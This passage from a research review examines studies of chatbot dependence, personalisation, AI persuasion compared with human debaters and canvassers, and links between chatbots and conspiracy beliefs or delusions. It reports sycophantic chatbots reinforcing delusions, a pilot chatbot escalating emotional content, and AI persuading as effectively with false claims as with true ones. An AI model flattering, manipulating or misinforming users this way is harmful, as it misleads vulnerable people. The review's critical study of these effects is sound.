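Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied dependence more directly in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

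In the March 2025 version, people who used the chatbot longer each day ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it, and they socialised less. But the researchers didn't assign how long people used it. Lonely people may talk to chatbots more, and adjusting for loneliness at the start only partly deals with that. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less, but the study had no comparison group that didn't use a chatbot, so the season could explain both changes.

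At the same length of use, people assigned to the engaging voice scored 0.11 points lower on emotional dependence, on a five-point scale, than people assigned to text. People assigned to personal conversations were also slightly less dependent than those assigned to open-ended ones, but slightly lonelier. These results don't fit a simple account in which warmth creates dependence. However, people used the engaging voice for about six minutes a day and text for about four. If the voice caused the extra use, and extra use causes dependence, then comparing people at equal lengths of use leaves out part of the voice's effect.

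Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, controlled the chatbot's behaviour more precisely. They steered its internal activity to make it seek or avoid a relationship with the user, to varying degrees, and people used it for 20 daily sessions. The relationship-seeking versions had some effects on attachment, according to a summary by a team at Google DeepMind. This is good evidence that a developer's choices can affect attachment, but the researchers steered how the chatbot behaved towards everyone, not what it inferred about each person.

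We can't tell much from this about whether people act on what a chatbot tells them. In work by Luettgau and colleagues, which the DeepMind team also cites, people reported following a chatbot's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. In an experiment by Landes and colleagues, however, people mostly rejected moral advice that came with bad reasons.

### Giving the chatbot a file on the user

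To test whether knowing the user matters, researchers have to change what the chatbot knows and keep everything else the same. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at DeepMind, 2026) did this with 992 people who sought relationship advice on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot had a summary of their earlier conversations. Another group's had a profile drawn from a long survey about their personality, life events and habits, and the control group's had neither.

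People clearly noticed the personalisation, but it hardly affected them. They felt closer to the chatbot as the week went on with all three versions. Averaged over the five days, closeness was 4.22 with the survey profile, 4.18 with memory and 4.16 with neither. The published figures imply a margin of error of about a quarter of a point for the survey group, so a large effect on closeness is unlikely. Personalisation also had no reliable effect on how many impossible suggestions people accepted from the chatbot, how much they thought they had disclosed or how much they regretted disclosing it.

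Personalisation made people less inclined to take the chatbot's advice after the first session, by roughly 0.35 to 0.4 standard deviations. In the memory group, the chatbot had nothing to remember yet, so the drop there must have come from the instruction to personalise, not from knowledge of the user. Perhaps the chatbot sounded presumptuous.

However, the rate at which people revealed personal information grew faster when their chatbot had memory, and they accepted more of its plausible suggestions. The researchers didn't correct these exploratory results for the number of comparisons they made, so some could be due to chance. They designed the trial to detect effects of about 0.3 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed smaller ones.

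In the study by Kirk and colleagues, some people's chatbots could see earlier conversations. Akbulut and colleagues report that this had no effect on how appealing people found the chatbot or on their social and emotional health. It did make people more likely to see the chatbot as a friend than as a tool. So in two trials, giving a chatbot a memory had little effect on people within a few weeks, at least on these measures.

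Neither trial directly tests the worry about Nadia. Jain and colleagues found that memory profiles made models agree with users more, but Akbulut and colleagues didn't report whether their personalised chatbots flattered people more than the control did. The control chatbot could also infer a lot about users from the conversation, as Nadia's could from her first message. These experiments therefore measure only the effect of giving a chatbot extra information about the user, not the whole effect of a user model.

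### Whether knowing someone helps to persuade them

Research on political and social arguments at first seemed to show something different. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) had 820 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, the odds that the opponent moved towards its side were 81.7% higher than in debates between people. Without that information, GPT-4's advantage over people was smaller and not statistically significant.

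*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, compared personalisation with other ways of making a model persuasive. The researchers personalised replies in three ways. They put the person's initial opinion and reasons into the prompt, trained models on conversations labelled with people's opinions and demographic details, and trained a reward model to use the same details to pick the most persuasive reply. Personalisation made the models more persuasive, but the gain was small compared with those from larger models and from post-training for persuasion. Across 91,000 conversations, the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them state more checkable factual claims.

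The two studies report their results in different units. An 81.7% increase in odds means that if half of the people who debated a human moved towards their opponent, about 64% of those who debated GPT-4 did. A standard conversion, d = ln(odds ratio) × √3/π, puts the effect at 0.33 standard deviations. *The Levers of Political Persuasion* measures opinions on a scale from 0 to 100. If we assume that opinions on such a scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, GPT-4's advantage would be about 8 points.

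Most of the disagreement comes from the studies making different comparisons. The 81.7% is the gap between GPT-4 with personal information and human debaters, so it includes any advantage GPT-4 had without that information. Measuring what the information added requires comparing GPT-4 with and without it. A significant result in one group and a non-significant result in the other don't establish that the two groups differ. With 820 people spread over several groups, the difference could be large or close to zero. *The Levers of Political Persuasion* compares persuasion with and without personal information, using far more data, and finds a small benefit.

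A profile may help a fixed message more than it helps a chatbot, which can respond to what people say. Akbulut and colleagues cite experiments by Matz and colleagues in which messages that ChatGPT had matched to people's personality or politics were more persuasive than unmatched ones, including on measures of how much people would pay or donate.

### Why AI beats expert persuaders

The largest recent study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the volume of information matters most. It compared AI models with increasingly skilled human persuaders. The targets were real people, unlike the simple program used in MindGames. In the main experiments, the targets rated a UK policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted about a non-political topic.

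| Human persuaders | Shift they produced, in points | How much further AI shifted people |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI's advantage over ordinary people is about the same as the roughly 8 points for GPT-4 with personal information. This study didn't test the effect of giving the AI more information about the person, but its models were much newer, and the researchers had told them to argue by supplying information.

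The AI wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far people shifted. Averages hide variation between individual conversations, and a length limit restricts more than facts, but the two findings support each other.

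The AI had no advantage over human persuaders at equal length, though we might expect it to keep some if it were winning because it understood people better. Human persuaders who said they had relied on stories, their partner's values or careful listening also did no better than those who had relied on facts, though they chose these methods themselves. So the AI's advantage doesn't seem to come from understanding people better. Understanding the other person may still contribute to persuasion, since the AI and the humans could be doing it about equally well.

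More troubling, false claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones, and people's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false.

The effects extended to low-stakes behaviour. In a separate experiment, people could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control conversation, the AI raised donations by an average of 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence.

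Most of these effects had faded when the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, typically ten months later. The AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. Talking to a chatbot every day might renew the effect each time, but the researchers did not test this.

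### Conspiracy theories and delusions

Chatbot persuasion can also do good. Costello, Pennycook and Rand showed in 2024 that conversations with an AI could reduce belief in conspiracy theories, and their paper's title calls the reduction durable. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, the study's follow-up lasted two months. They also cite a 2026 paper by Costello and others reporting that language models can effectively convince people to *believe* conspiracy theories. Together, the papers suggest that the benefit depends on what the chatbot is arguing for. They are evidence that chatbots influence people, but they don't show that chatbots do this by modeling the user.

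Reports of chatbots strengthening delusions are far more serious and much harder to interpret. Cheng and colleagues refer to incidents in which people linked sycophantic AI to delusions, self-harm and suicide. These reports come largely from journalists and lawsuits. They can establish what someone typed and what the chatbot answered, but not what would have happened to the same person without the chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues go too far when they write that a conversation with sycophantic AI "has been shown" to make self-harm more likely in severe cases, since their source is a newspaper article about one teenager.

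One plausible mechanism is a loop in which someone mentions a suspicion, the chatbot treats it as reasonable, and the person returns with a stronger version, which becomes part of the text the chatbot responds to. Sycophancy would contribute to this, and Fang and colleagues cite research showing that chatbots also mirror the emotion in users' messages. In a two-day pilot with 119 people, Akbulut and colleagues saw their own chatbot escalate the emotional content of some conversations, and they rewrote its instructions before the main trial. The trial's reassuring results therefore come from a chatbot with this behaviour reduced.

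The chatbot's effect on the person is less certain. A person who is becoming unwell may talk to a chatbot more and say stranger things to it, so transcripts of delusional spirals can't show whether the chatbot was causing the decline or responding to it. A chatbot that tends to agree with users could also reinforce a delusion without having an internal model of the user.

Researchers can't estimate from these studies how often chatbot users develop delusions. The trials didn't measure delusions, and they were too small to detect rare ones. The three-week study had four groups of roughly 340 people, and even with no cases in one group, the true rate could still be almost 1%. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, so even one case in 100,000 would mean thousands of people. To know how many of those cases chatbots had caused, researchers would also need the rate among similar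 people who don't use them.
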